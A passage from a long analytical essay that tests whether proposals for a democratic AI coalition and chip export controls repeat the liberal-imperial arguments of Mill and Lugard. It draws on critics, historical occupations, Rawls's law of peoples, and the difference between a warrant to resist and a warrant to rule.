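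In 1919 the covenant of the League of Nations gave trusteeship a legal form. The League placed former German and Ottoman territories under the victorious powers as mandates, and Article 22 described the wellbeing of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Lugard thought the same principle should cover every colony. But he argued that the League could not accept complaints directly from Africans, because this would weaken the ruling power's authority. Each power would report on its own conduct, and he acknowledged that these reports would be one-sided. He wrote that complete independence was "not as yet visible on the horizon of time".

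### What the conclusion depends on

Mill's argument depends most on two of the premises, that foreign rule benefits the governed and that they could not secure the same benefits alone. If Indians could have governed themselves, Mill's rule against paternalism would have forbidden Britain to govern them, even if it had better institutions and would have governed India better. If they could not govern themselves and British rule did not improve their lives, the British failed the test he set for despotism. Better institutions matter only as a reason to expect good results, and they are a weak reason by themselves. Mill thought Britain had meddled in Canada until the Canadians rebelled, even though British institutions were then among the freest in the world.

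The threat from a rival can strengthen the case for imperial rule but cannot justify it alone. In 1839 Britain and the other great powers guaranteed Belgium's independence, and nobody concluded that Britain should govern Belgium. To justify ruling a country rather than just protecting it, a defender of empire must also claim that its people cannot govern themselves. Pointing to a rival also lowers the standard for rulers, from the real improvement Mill required to being better than the rival, such as the Germans.

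Mill's case also does not depend on benefit to the rest of the world, and he had only contempt for a colony run as a "human cattle farm" for outsiders' profit. That benefit matters more to Lugard, who uses it to deny that the inhabitants may refuse. The promise that rule will end follows from Mill's reason for allowing it. If a people's incapacity justifies despotism, the despotism must end when the incapacity does. A ruler who keeps postponing the end of despotism either thinks the people will never be ready or has another reason for staying.

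Someone who thinks a people has a right to govern itself, even badly, could accept all five premises, agree that foreigners would govern better, and still reject the conclusion. Mill says in *On Liberty* that he does not rely on abstract right and judges by utility, meaning the permanent interests of human beings capable of progress.

### Sincerity and race

Many defenders of empire believed what they wrote, and some criticised their own side even though it hurt them. In 1866 Mill became chairman of a committee that tried to have Edward Eyre, the former governor of Jamaica, prosecuted for murder after his forces had killed more than 400 people while suppressing a rebellion. Lugard had spent years fighting the slave trade. He also attacked the trade in cheap spirits, and called it "a disgrace to an administration" that nearly half of southern Nigeria's revenue came from them. Critics who treat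 the liberal argument as a cover for greed have trouble explaining such behaviour. Yet an honest official can be wrong about what people need, and the people under Mill's and Lugard's governments had little power to correct such mistakes.

Mill thought a people's rank depended on its institutions and history. He used the word "race" loosely, often to mean a society, but he rejected the idea that biology fixed a people's abilities. In 1850 he publicly attacked the writer Thomas Carlyle for claiming that black people were born to serve whites, and argued that the Greeks had learned their first lessons in civilisation from black Egyptians. Since institutions can change, Mill could consistently say that Indians would one day govern themselves. In practice, the line he drew between peoples who were ready for self-government and those who were not still fell close to a racial one. When he praised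 Britain for freeing colonies from interference, he meant those "of European race".

Lugard ranked peoples partly by ancestry. He suggested judging how much "negro blood" a person had by their hair, credited lighter-skinned groups with greater powers of organisation, and compared the typical African to an attractive child. The experts he cited on African self-government included Lothrop Stoddard, an American advocate of white supremacy. Lugard made exceptions, praising the political organisation of the Baganda and the Yoruba, and he expected education to bring progress. But a ruler who believes that ancestry limits what a people can do has much less reason to expect his rule to end.

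### Did liberalism lead to empire?

Historians of political thought disagree about whether Mill's exception was an avoidable mistake. In *Liberalism and Empire*, Mehta (1999) traces it to liberal thought itself. He argues that liberals say everyone is entitled to freedom but also assume that a person needs certain capacities to use it. When they met people who lived in unfamiliar ways, they took the difference as proof that those people lacked the capacities, and saw Indians as backward or infantile. *On Liberty* fits this pattern well. Mill states a universal principle, exempts children from it, and then exempts whole societies for the same reason.

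Mehta argues that the urge to empire comes from within liberal thinking, not that liberals must be imperialists, as Stuenkel (2013) notes in a *Book review*. If Mehta is right, dropping the word "civilization" would not protect later liberals from that urge. They might replace it with some other qualification for self-rule, sincerely believe that anyone can meet it, and again be the ones who decide who has. To avoid this, they would have to find out what other peoples value about their own ways of life before asking how far those peoples have come.

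Pitts argues in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) that support for empire was a departure from earlier liberal thought. Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Bentham all attacked European expansion in the late eighteenth century. Smith thought that most customs, including European ones, were reasonable responses to circumstances, so a wealthier society had no general right to look down on a poorer one. Burke objected to the unaccountable power of colonial rulers. In France, Benjamin Constant later warned that a free nation loses some of its liberty by holding subjects abroad. By the 1830s, leading liberals had become much more confident in their own nations and in Europe's superiority, and Mill and the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville defended imperial rule.

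The change from Bentham to Mill is Pitts's best evidence. Both men judged governments by their effects on human welfare, but Bentham wanted to free the colonies and Mill defended despotism over India, so their moral theory cannot explain the difference by itself. Burke is harder to classify, because Pitts counts him as a liberal opponent of empire while Mehta presents him as a conservative who saw what liberals missed. Forman-Barzilai suspects that what Pitts calls Smith's respect for distant peoples may partly have been a lack of interest in them.

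The early critics show that liberals did not have to support empire, and Mehta does not claim otherwise. Their example does not settle whether liberals are always inclined to support it, and more so when their countries become powerful. On Pitts's view, later liberals can draw on Smith and Bentham for arguments against ruling others, and critics should judge each project by what its supporters assume about foreigners and themselves. A sudden rise in national self-confidence would be a good reason to check those assumptions again.

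Liberal opposition to conquest did not always prevent it. Richard Cobden and John Bright, the leaders of the British free-trade movement, criticised imperial expansion well after the 1830s. *Liberal Politics and Empire* (Prevost and Sharpe, 2024) describes the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson's 1953 argument that expanding trade led Britain to seek informal control over new territories, and to annex them where informal control was impossible. Later liberals who want only open markets might therefore still build an empire if their governments intervene whenever trade meets resistance.

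In *Alibis of Empire*, Mantena (2010) describes how the case for empire changed when the promise of improvement lost its credibility. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, many British officials and writers concluded that trying to civilise Indians had been dangerous, but not that Britain should leave. The legal scholar Henry Maine described India as a traditional society, held together by custom and kinship, that was breaking apart through contact with modern institutions. Officials could then present British rule as protection against a breakdown it had helped to cause. The "alibi" in Mantena's title is this shift of responsibility from the rulers to the supposed nature of the society they ruled.

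This way of thinking favoured indirect rule, in which the colonial power governed through local rulers and customs. Under Lugard's system in northern Nigeria, each emir kept his court, treasury and officials, and issued orders in his own name. But he had to follow the British Resident's advice on general policy, and he could not raise an army. Lugard promised progress but warned that going too fast with African peoples was more dangerous than going too slowly. He said unrest in India and Egypt was a sign of success, because Britain had taught those countries to value freedom. If protest as well as calm showed that British rule was working, nothing its subjects did could count as a reason to end it.

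Mehta and Pitts mainly help a reader judge a liberal project when it begins. Mantena's history gives a reason to keep watching it, since its supporters may keep the power after abandoning their original justification for it. Defenders of a later project could guard against this by stating in advance which results would count as failure, what they would give up if those results occurred, and who other than themselves would decide.

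## The charge that the AI proposals repeat the imperial argument

Most critics of a democratic AI coalition never mention Mill or Lugard. Some object that poorer countries would have to live under rules they did not help write. Others object to how Amodei divides the world into democracies and autocracies, or point out that the story of a race with China suits the companies that tell it. These objections are independent of one another, and only some have much to do with empire.

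### Who writes the rules

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute answered Amodei's June 2026 essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan welcomes the half on domestic regulation, in which Amodei wants outside testers to check the most powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and governments to be able to block models that fail. He objects to the international half, where developing countries appear once, as places to which the coalition could help bring AI's benefits. Yet many of them have hospitals with little spare capacity and poorly defended computer networks, so an engineered disease or a wave of cyberattacks might hurt them more than it would hurt the coalition's members.

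Ryan argues that those who have to obey rules should help to write them, and that inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, including rival countries. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an inspection system designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification for AI, with the most exposed states central to setting the standards. A body broader than any one coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Ryan admits that this would be difficult. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for biological weapons before the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

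Ryan is right about what Amodei's essay contains. The nuclear example is more awkward, because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all the others. India has refused to sign it largely for that reason. Still, by taking part in the negotiations, the non-nuclear states got better, though unequal, terms, including promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament.

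*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar complaint about two essays on AGI from the American technology industry. In both essays, the most prominent beneficiaries are people in the developing world who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian government, but these people have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. Mill wrote about Indians in much the same way. Many charities and vaccine programmes also write this way about the people they help, but they are not called empires, because those people can usually refuse the help. The complaint becomes a charge of imperialism only if poorer countries cannot refuse what the coalition offers.

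*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), a legal paper, compares the spread of EU-style AI law to the old demand that a society adopt European norms before Europeans would admit it to the family of nations. It cites the example of Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who argued that Spain could lawfully compel native peoples who resisted Christian preaching or free trade. The modern half of the comparison is weak. One of its cases is a Brazilian bill that shares much of its vocabulary with the EU's AI Act, but Brazil's own senators approved that bill, and legislators routinely borrow from foreign laws. Amodei's coalition would be a closer match to the old demand, since a country's access to chips would depend on accepting the members' standards.

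### Good democracies and bad autocracies

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the magazine Current Affairs' reply to the essay Amodei published in January 2026, criticizes the coalition's division between democratic and authoritarian states. It points out that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it will attack other countries. It argues that other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive, and by that test it considers the United States much more dangerous than China. Its evidence includes the Vietnam War, the wars after September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland.

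Current Affairs also dislikes the word "entente", the name of one of the alliances that went to war in 1914. Two heavily armed blocs can turn a local quarrel into a world war. Each side sees the other's defensive measures as preparation for an attack, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Amodei does not discuss it. The magazine would rather see the United States work with China and strengthen the United Nations.

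British history supports the distinction between repressive and aggressive states, since nineteenth-century Britain had one of the freest governments in the world and also the largest empire. But China's record abroad is less reassuring than the magazine suggests. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. A country's record also shows only what it did when others could resist, while the proposals concern a time when others might be unable to. That is a reason to worry about either the United States or China having such a large lead in AI.

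*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether the winner of a race to superintelligence would still be a democracy. Advocates of an American project to build it argue that American dominance would be preferable to China's because the United States is a liberal democracy. But a project run as a race would not answer to the public, and the people who controlled the result might not have to either. The United States could therefore win the race but lose the liberal and democratic character that was meant to justify its dominance. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, adds that nobody voted for AGI. Amodei, replying to a different criticism that week, wrote that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI.

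In *Pax Silica* (2026), Steve Howell, a British journalist and former adviser to Jeremy Corbyn, focuses more on who has joined the American coalition of that name so far. Britain joined in December 2025, and Howell found one written question about it in Parliament and no debate. The members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, and Howell treats their membership as proof that Amodei's talk of democracies is hypocritical.

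Howell says that Amodei's 2024 essay sketched the thinking behind Pax Silica, but he gives no evidence that American officials got the idea there, and their aims seem to have been different. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, Washington appears to have chosen members for what they could contribute, such as chip-making skill or minerals, and at least three have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. The membership list is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity, but better evidence of what may happen to his entry conditions when a government that needs capital and minerals applies them.

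### Who profits from the race

The charge of commercial interest is the best documented. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the lobbying to 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer put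 its size at over $1.5 billion.

Some critics go further and deny that there is a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one who calls the US–China race for dominance largely "a fiction", on the grounds that almost only Westerners promote it and that the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. There is plainly a competition, however Beijing describes it. But the case for urgency depends on the claim that China's government is seeking a decisive advantage over everyone else, and there is much less evidence for that.

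A commercial motive is a reason to check what a company says about China, but it does not make the statement false. Companies also use the idea of an AI race with China to support opposing policies. Anthropic uses it to argue against selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei has also asked for the government to have the power to block models, including his own company's. Ryan calls this a marked departure from the industry's position. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers.

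Mill seems to have believed what he wrote in defence of his employer, the East India Company, but that did not make him a neutral judge of its record. The sensible response to Amodei, as to Mill, is to give less weight to figures that only his company can supply and more to those that outsiders can test.

### Critics who do mention empire

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, explicitly compares AI companies to empires. In an interview for *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’* (Kuo, 2025), she said that they take data that is not theirs, exploit labour and control research by employing the researchers. She said they also present themselves as a good empire that has to beat an evil one, usually China, and claim a civilizing mission to bring modernity to everyone. In another interview, *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), she noted that the British said they were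 better than the Dutch, and the French said they were better than the British.

The good empire and the civilizing mission do resemble premises of the liberal argument. But Hao's main target is companies, above all OpenAI, and much of her reporting concerns cases like that of the Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI for about $2 an hour. This shows how an AI company treated its contractors, but it is weak evidence of the terms that a group of states would offer to other states. In *Toppling the AI Empire*, a later interview with Giussani, Hao also described the American government as a second empire that is trying to use the companies while they try to use it.

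Other writers apply the language of empire to Pax Silica. Wertheim (2026), in *Who says ‘we’ white man?*, accuses it of "reinventing colonialism for the digital age", and The Wire's *Has India Walked Into a Trap by Joining a US-Led AI Alliance* says Washington expects its allies to conform to an "imperial vision". Howell uses the word "vassals". Someone could accept all these judgments of American foreign policy without finding a flaw in Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's reasoning.

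The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks this way of talking about technology has become more polemical than analytical. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he complains that critics imagine an all-powerful centre and a helpless colony, when real empires were run cheaply and delegated much of their rule to local princes and merchants who did well out of the arrangement. He means this as a warning against loose comparisons, and it is a fair one. It also makes the comparison with an AI coalition easier, because a coalition too would work through governments with their own reasons for taking part.

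In his June essay, Amodei himself cites the East India Company as an example of a company so powerful that it captured the state or began to behave like one, and he worries that AI companies could do the same. He concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks on their power. One such check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

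But he treats the East India Company as a problem for Britain, and the people who had most to fear from it lived in India. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it kept collecting them through a famine late that decade that may have killed millions. Parliament then did roughly what Amodei recommends. From 1784 a government board supervised the Company, and each checked the other, but Indians had no vote in either. Checks between an AI company and the American government could likewise protect Americans well and still leave everyone else without a vote in either.

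### The premises side by side

None of these critics sets the advocates' claims beside the premises of Mill and Lugard, so the comparison in this table is a reconstruction.

| Imperial premise | Nearest AI claim | Closest match | Clearest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some societies have better institutions | The most powerful nations should be democracies (Amodei, June 2026) | Institutions at home qualify a state to lead abroad | Amodei ranks governments, not peoples, and wants limits on democracies too |
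| Rule by the better-governed society benefits the governed | A coalition could help bring AI's benefits to developing countries (Amodei, June 2026) | The leading states decide what counts as a benefit | They offer goods and membership, not government |
| The governed cannot yet secure these benefits alone | A country three years behind in AI could be like swordsmen facing Marines (Amodei, June 2026) | The weaker side depends on the stronger | The weakness is technological, and export controls can cause it |
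| Otherwise a worse power or disorder will prevail | The free world's survival is at stake if China leads (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Holding back looks irresponsible | The advocates also fear for their own countries |
| Everyone gains, and rule ends or others share in it | Ideally the whole world would join (Amodei, June 2026) | No date, and no outside judge of who is ready | Countries that meet the standards can join from the start |

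The two arguments differ more in their conclusions than in their premises. Mill and Lugard defended government without consent, whereas Amodei defends control over the supply of AI and conditions for sharing it. Amodei's conclusion is weaker and so needs less support, which means that premises that failed to justify British rule in India might still justify a coalition.

The third row is the poorest match, although Mill's defence of despotism depended on its premise that the subject people could not improve by themselves. No advocate of the coalition says this of Kenyans or Indonesians. They would lack chips, and if the coalition refused to sell chips to anyone outside it, as one sentence of the June essay implies, it would create the dependence that made its help valuable.

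### What the resemblance can prove

If an argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion, its form is invalid, and any other argument of that form also fails as it stands. The imperial argument went from the true premise that a British government answered to British voters to the false conclusion that it was entitled to decide for Indians. Anthropic comes close to the same step when it says that elected governments should be responsible for shaping the rules on AI. An American election gives the winner authority over Americans, but it gives a Kenyan no obvious reason to accept the winner's decisions. Pope Leo XIV, in an encyclical that Howell quotes, rejects a cruder version of this step, "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

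The advocates can repair the step by adding a premise, such as that a particular rule prevents harm across borders or that the countries subject to it have agreed to it. They do not need the step to justify denying chips to a military rival, so the flaw does not affect that part of the plan.

An argument can also fail because a premise is false, but that does not show that similar arguments fail. Mill was wrong about what Indians could do, but his error is not evidence about how quickly Huawei can make chips or what the Chinese government would do with a lead. A critic who says that the proposals repeat the imperial argument therefore has to say which part they repeat. If that part is a false premise, the critic must also show that it is false in the new case.

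History can also give people a reason to doubt their own judgment. The liberal defenders of empire tended to err in one direction, overrating the benefits of their rule and underrating the people under it. In 1922 Lugard could see no prospect of complete independence for the colonies, but Nigeria became independent 38 years later. His confidence was poor evidence that he was right. Suppose that nine in ten powerful people feel sure they are doing good when they are, and eight in ten feel equally sure when they are not. Hearing such a person express certainty should then raise an observer's odds that the person is right by only an eighth. Certainty is weak evidence whenever people who are wrong are about as likely to express it as people who are right. It is better to look for evidence that would be different if the leaders were wrong, such as whether countries that are free to leave an arrangement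 stay in it.

The size of this correction depends on which cases are counted. Strong states will look arrogant if the sample contains only empires, and generous if it contains only the Marshall Plan. A fair sample would include every case in which a strong state said it was acting for the good of others, some of which went well.

The Allied occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 fit every premise of the imperial argument, and its conclusion. American officials thought their institutions were better, expected the defeated peoples to benefit, and doubted that those peoples would get rid of militarism by themselves. They soon also feared that the Soviet Union would fill any power vacuum. They governed without consent, and General MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's new constitution in about a week. Yet many people who condemn the British Empire approve of what the Americans did in Japan.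 Unless these people are mistaken about the occupations, a policy's resemblance to the imperial argument is not enough to condemn it.

Defenders of the postwar occupations can point to facts that the bare form of the argument leaves out. Germany and Japan had attacked their neighbours and surrendered, so their aggression, rather than any supposed backwardness, justified occupying them. The Allies had also said in the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945 that they would leave Japan once it had disarmed and had a peaceful government freely chosen by its people. The main occupation of Japan ended in 1952, although the United States kept Okinawa until 1972 and still has bases in the country. By contrast, a neutral country that declines to join the AI coalition has attacked nobody, and the coalition's advocates have not said when its control over chips would end. They are, however, asking for far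 less power than MacArthur had in Japan.

The Soviet Union, which occupied eastern Germany in the same years, also said that it had a better system and was protecting Germans from something worse. West Germans elected a national parliament in 1949, while East Germans had no free national election until 1990. The occupiers made similar arguments, but only the western ones were democracies, so the difference in outcome gives some support to Amodei's belief that it matters whether the leading power is a democracy. However, the United States was also a democracy when it occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934. In 1917, the American-led gendarmerie dissolved the Haitian parliament for refusing to adopt a constitution that the US government wanted.

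## Whether democracy is a different warrant from civilization

Mill and Lugard thought that Britain's institutions entitled it to govern peoples they placed lower on a scale of social development. Advocates of a democratic AI coalition also think that better institutions qualify some states to lead. They can answer that the resemblance ends there, because they rank states by whether their governments are democratic or autocratic, while the imperialists ranked peoples by civilization.

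### What regime type measures

Civilizational rank was a judgment on everyone in a society, including its farmers and children, whereas regime type concerns how a few people get and keep office. In 1980 mainland China and Taiwan were both one-party states. Taiwan's government lifted martial law in 1987, and voters there first elected their president directly in 1996, while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on the mainland. The two governments cannot have diverged because Chinese people are unfit for elections.

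Anthropic also draws the line at authoritarian rule. It says it worries about any powerful authoritarian system with frontier AI, and it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime best able to use AI to entrench its rule. Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression and points out that they "have no voice in the actions of their government". He thinks North Korea is more repressive than China but worries about it less because it has no significant AI industry, so he is not ranking countries by how civilized they are.

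The policy is less selective than the principle behind it. A ban on selling advanced chips to China stops hospitals as well as the army from buying them. Anthropic's reason is that the Party has jurisdiction over Chinese laboratories and their work. That is a fair reason to refuse the sale, but ordinary Chinese people still bear part of the burden of containing a government they did not choose.

Regimes can also change fast. Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain as a dictator since the 1930s, died in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in June 1977. A country like that could go from being excluded from the coalition to joining it within two years, whereas Lugard could not yet foresee African independence. Democracies can end as quickly. Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and by July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

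The criteria are also public. Anyone can ask whether the opposition got onto the ballot, whether the loser left office and whether a court can stop a minister. Ghanaians can ask this of the United States as easily as Americans can ask it of Ghana, whereas Lugard's scale gave Africans no way to rate Britain lower. When Ghana's ruling party lost the December 2024 election, its candidate conceded before the official result, while Donald Trump never conceded the 2020 American election.

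Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because he does not know which values are right, and in Situational Awareness he hopes that very different values can go on flourishing side by side. Mill and Lugard could not have given this reason, because they justified colonial rule as a means of improvement and so had to claim to know what counted as improvement.

Aschenbrenner's doubt about values is attractive, but it counts against any power that others cannot resist, including an elected government. Democracies correct errors because the people who suffer from a mistake can vote against whoever made it. If Washington set a bad AI rule for Kenya, Kenyans could not vote against the officials who set it. Yet Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He could reply that nobody needs a theory of the good life to forbid AI-designed plagues,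 and that people have to survive to correct anything. That reply works for plagues, but it is a much weaker defense of rules about which country's chips a government may buy.

### Incapacity and powerlessness

Mill also ranked societies largely by their institutions, and he expected the lower ones to rise. Talking about governments instead of races is therefore not enough to distinguish the AI proposals from his argument. A willingness to criticise one's own country is not enough either, since Mill wanted large reforms in Britain and moved an amendment in Parliament in 1867 to give women the vote.

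The main difference between the two warrants is what people under bad government supposedly lack. Mill thought Indians lacked the capacity to improve through free discussion, and on his view people who lack it may need a foreign government to teach them. Amodei thinks Chinese people lack the power to remove their rulers, and he praises the dissidents who try. People in that position need the obstacle removed, but they don't need a foreign government afterwards.

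This difference is important, but it did not protect Iraqis from foreign rule. In February 2003 George W. Bush told an audience in Washington that people had once wrongly called German and Japanese culture incapable of sustaining democracy, and he thought those who doubted Iraq were wrong too. Although he had rejected Mill's premise about incapacity, three months later an American administrator, Paul Bremer, was governing Iraq by decree. Bremer dissolved the army and opened most of the economy to full foreign ownership without a vote by Iraqis. Foreign rule lasted about a year.

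Amodei comes closest to Mill when he turns to history. He suggests that autocracy might become unworkable, as feudalism did with the Industrial Revolution, and that democracy may prove the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future. This is a claim about stages of development, and its historical half is weak. Industrialisation may have ended feudalism, but it did not always lead to democracy. Imperial Germany industrialised under an emperor who appointed its chancellor, and the Soviet Union industrialised under Stalin.

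The comparison also conflicts with the rest of his essay. Feudal states had trouble competing with industrial ones, whereas Amodei fears that autocracy with powerful AI would work so well that nobody could ever overthrow it. If autocracy has no place in an age of AI, that must be because it would be intolerable, and the industrial revolution is no evidence for that moral judgment. The judgment may still be right. But someone who thinks a form of government is already doomed can easily see foreign pressure on it as only hastening its end.

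### Two kinds of liberal international order

International lawyers were arguing about regime type long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations, including the Soviet Union, opened membership to "peace-loving" states and asked little about how those states governed themselves. *Two liberalisms* (Simpson, 2001) calls this outlook Charter liberalism, after the UN Charter, and contrasts it with liberal anti-pluralism. Charter liberals leave domestic arrangements to each state, while liberal anti-pluralists are willing to override the sovereignty of some states in pursuit of liberal aims. Under the second view, a state's protection from interference depends partly on its form of government.

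The change can happen inside an existing alliance. Twelve countries founded NATO in 1949 to defend western Europe against a Soviet invasion. Their treaty mentioned democracy, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed. *Outlaw states* (Simpson 2004) opens an account of the "shift to anti-pluralism" with NATO's fiftieth-anniversary dinner in April 1999, where Tony Blair said that shared values of democracy, the rule of law and human rights made it "more than a military alliance". NATO was bombing Serbia that month without authority from the UN Security Council. Many people thought the bombing was right because of Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Even if they were right, the members had given themselves a job that was not in the 1949 treaty.

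Seven years later the Princeton Project, a group of American foreign-policy experts, proposed a Concert of Democracies that could authorise force when the Security Council would not. Members would select themselves, and the group expected Mexico to be one. Simpson (2016), in *The End of the End of History*, objects that regular elections were enough to qualify Mexico, regardless of what its drug war was doing to the people who lived there. A drawback of public criteria is that elections end up counting for more than whether the police kill people, because outsiders can check elections much more easily.

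Western governments have not always accepted the results of foreign elections. Simpson discusses the legal scholar Phil Chan's list of elected governments that met with Western hostility, in Palestine, Venezuela, Algeria and Austria. In Algeria, the army cancelled the second round of an election in January 1992, when Islamists were about to win, and Western governments largely went along with it. They had serious reasons to dislike the likely winners. But an outsider who reserves the right to reject the result is applying a second, usually less public test beyond whether a country holds elections.

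Simpson later thought he had drawn his original contrast too sharply. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but exempts the Security Council's enforcement measures. Liberal anti-pluralists are also selective about whose sovereignty they would override. The United States supported international trials for Yugoslav war criminals, but in 2002 Congress passed a law authorising the president to use force to free any American held by the International Criminal Court.

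The international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit, in *Liberal Hierarchy and the Licence to Use Force* (2005), opposed proposals to give democracies special rights over the use of force. Such a hierarchy gives democracies a permission that other states lack and also removes a protection from non-democracies. The entente strategy of 2024 came fairly close to this, with its military pressure and its mission to promote democracy. Amodei's coalition of June 2026 does not, because it gives members no special licence to use force against outsiders, who instead lose access to chips.

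### Rawls and decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a liberal society should treat societies that are not liberal. He called some of them "decent". A decent people has no aggressive aims and respects a short list of human rights, including freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its government need not hold elections, but it must consult the various groups in society, allow dissent and answer objections seriously. Rawls's example was an imaginary country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims could hold the highest offices but people of other religions could worship freely and had a say.

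Rawls thought that liberal peoples should accept Kazanistan as an equal. *International Toleration* (Tan 2005) explains that, in Rawls's view, denying decent peoples international legitimacy would violate liberalism's own principle of toleration. Tan contrasts Rawls with cosmopolitan liberals, who start from individuals. They can reply that a woman in Kazanistan who wants a vote gains nothing from the world's respect for her people, and that tolerating her government means siding with it against her. This is a good objection to praising Kazanistan, but it does not show that a foreign government may set the country's rules, since she has no vote in that government either.

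Few existing autocracies would meet Rawls's standard, and China falls far short of it because of its treatment of the Uyghurs. His theory therefore does not weaken the case for refusing chips to Beijing, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the coalition plan. Rawls thought that a liberal government should not pay decent peoples to become more liberal, because self-determination is a good that foreign policy should respect, though its citizens could raise private money for the purpose. The 2024 strategy did more or less what he advised against by offering AI's benefits to countries that helped to promote democracy.

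The June version is closer to Rawls. Candidates would agree to renounce AI-powered repression and accept particular safeguards, and Kazanistan could do both without changing who may hold office. But decent peoples are full members of Rawls's society of peoples, whose principles they would endorse for themselves from a fair starting position. Under Amodei's plan, a group of democracies would write the standards and later members would sign up to them, which would give the later members a lesser standing.

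### The missing mandate

Even if everything the advocates say about democratic institutions is true, it does not follow that a government chosen by its own citizens may decide for anyone else. A mayor who wins by a landslide in Lyon gains no powers in Marseille, however clean the vote was and however corrupt Marseille's mayor is.

Liberals have sometimes filled gaps like this by imagining that people agreed. Simpson points out in *Imagined Consent* that an imaginary social contract has shaped liberal thought for centuries, and that international lawyers imagine consent too. Imagined consent can be useful in philosophy, where a state of nature has no real inhabitants to ask. But Lugard applied it to living people when he felt sure that Africans would agree to contribute to imperial defence if they understood. A small country might well accept an AI safety standard if it understood the danger,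 but the coalition could ask its government rather than assume its consent.

The easier of defenders' two replies is that autocrats do not speak for their subjects either. Nobody in China has voted freely on whether the army should have AI, so when Beijing rejects a rule, the Chinese people have not necessarily done so. This is true, and it weakens any autocrat's claim that foreign criticism insults the nation. But it implies only that the Chinese people have no representative, not that the United States represents them.

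The reply also fails for most of the states whose position is in question. Brazil, Ghana and Indonesia hold competitive elections. If elections confer the authority to decide, the Brazilian government has that authority over Brazilians and Washington does not. By the same principle, these countries have a claim to help write any rules they will have to follow. Mill could avoid this conclusion because he thought Indians were not ready to choose, but an advocate who thinks everyone is ready cannot avoid it that way.

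The other reply is better. Nobody needs a mandate from an aggressor to stop its aggression, or from a secret police force to stop helping it. If a government is about to use AI to attack its neighbours, they may defend themselves, and others may help them, without waiting for the attacker's citizens to vote.

This right to resist does not depend on being a democracy. Vietnam was a one-party state when it invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and drove out a regime that had killed well over a million of its own people. Tanzania, also a one-party state, overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda a few months later, after he had invaded its territory. Their case for invading rested on what the Khmer Rouge and Amin had done, and a democracy in the same position would have had no stronger case.

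A warrant to resist does not include a warrant to rule. Stopping the Khmer Rouge did not entitle Vietnam to choose Cambodia's leaders, but the Vietnamese army stayed for about ten years and propped up a government it had installed. Vietnam had some excuse for staying while the Khmer Rouge were still fighting from the Thai border. A warrant to resist depends on what somebody has done or is about to do and ends when the danger does, whereas a warrant to rule covers people who have done nothing and has no obvious end.

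Much of the coalition plan needs only a warrant to resist. That warrant covers refusing to sell chips to the Chinese army and helping Taiwan defend itself against cyberattacks. It also covers refusing to supply the tools of mass surveillance, since a seller does not need the buyer's permission to decline. It does not cover standards for a neutral country that threatens nobody, unless they concern a danger that would cross its borders. Amodei's hope that democratic intelligence services will weaken autocracies from the inside is a borderline case. The targets may deserve it, but the people who live there would have to cope with whatever came next, and dissidents there often disagree about whether foreign pressure helps them.

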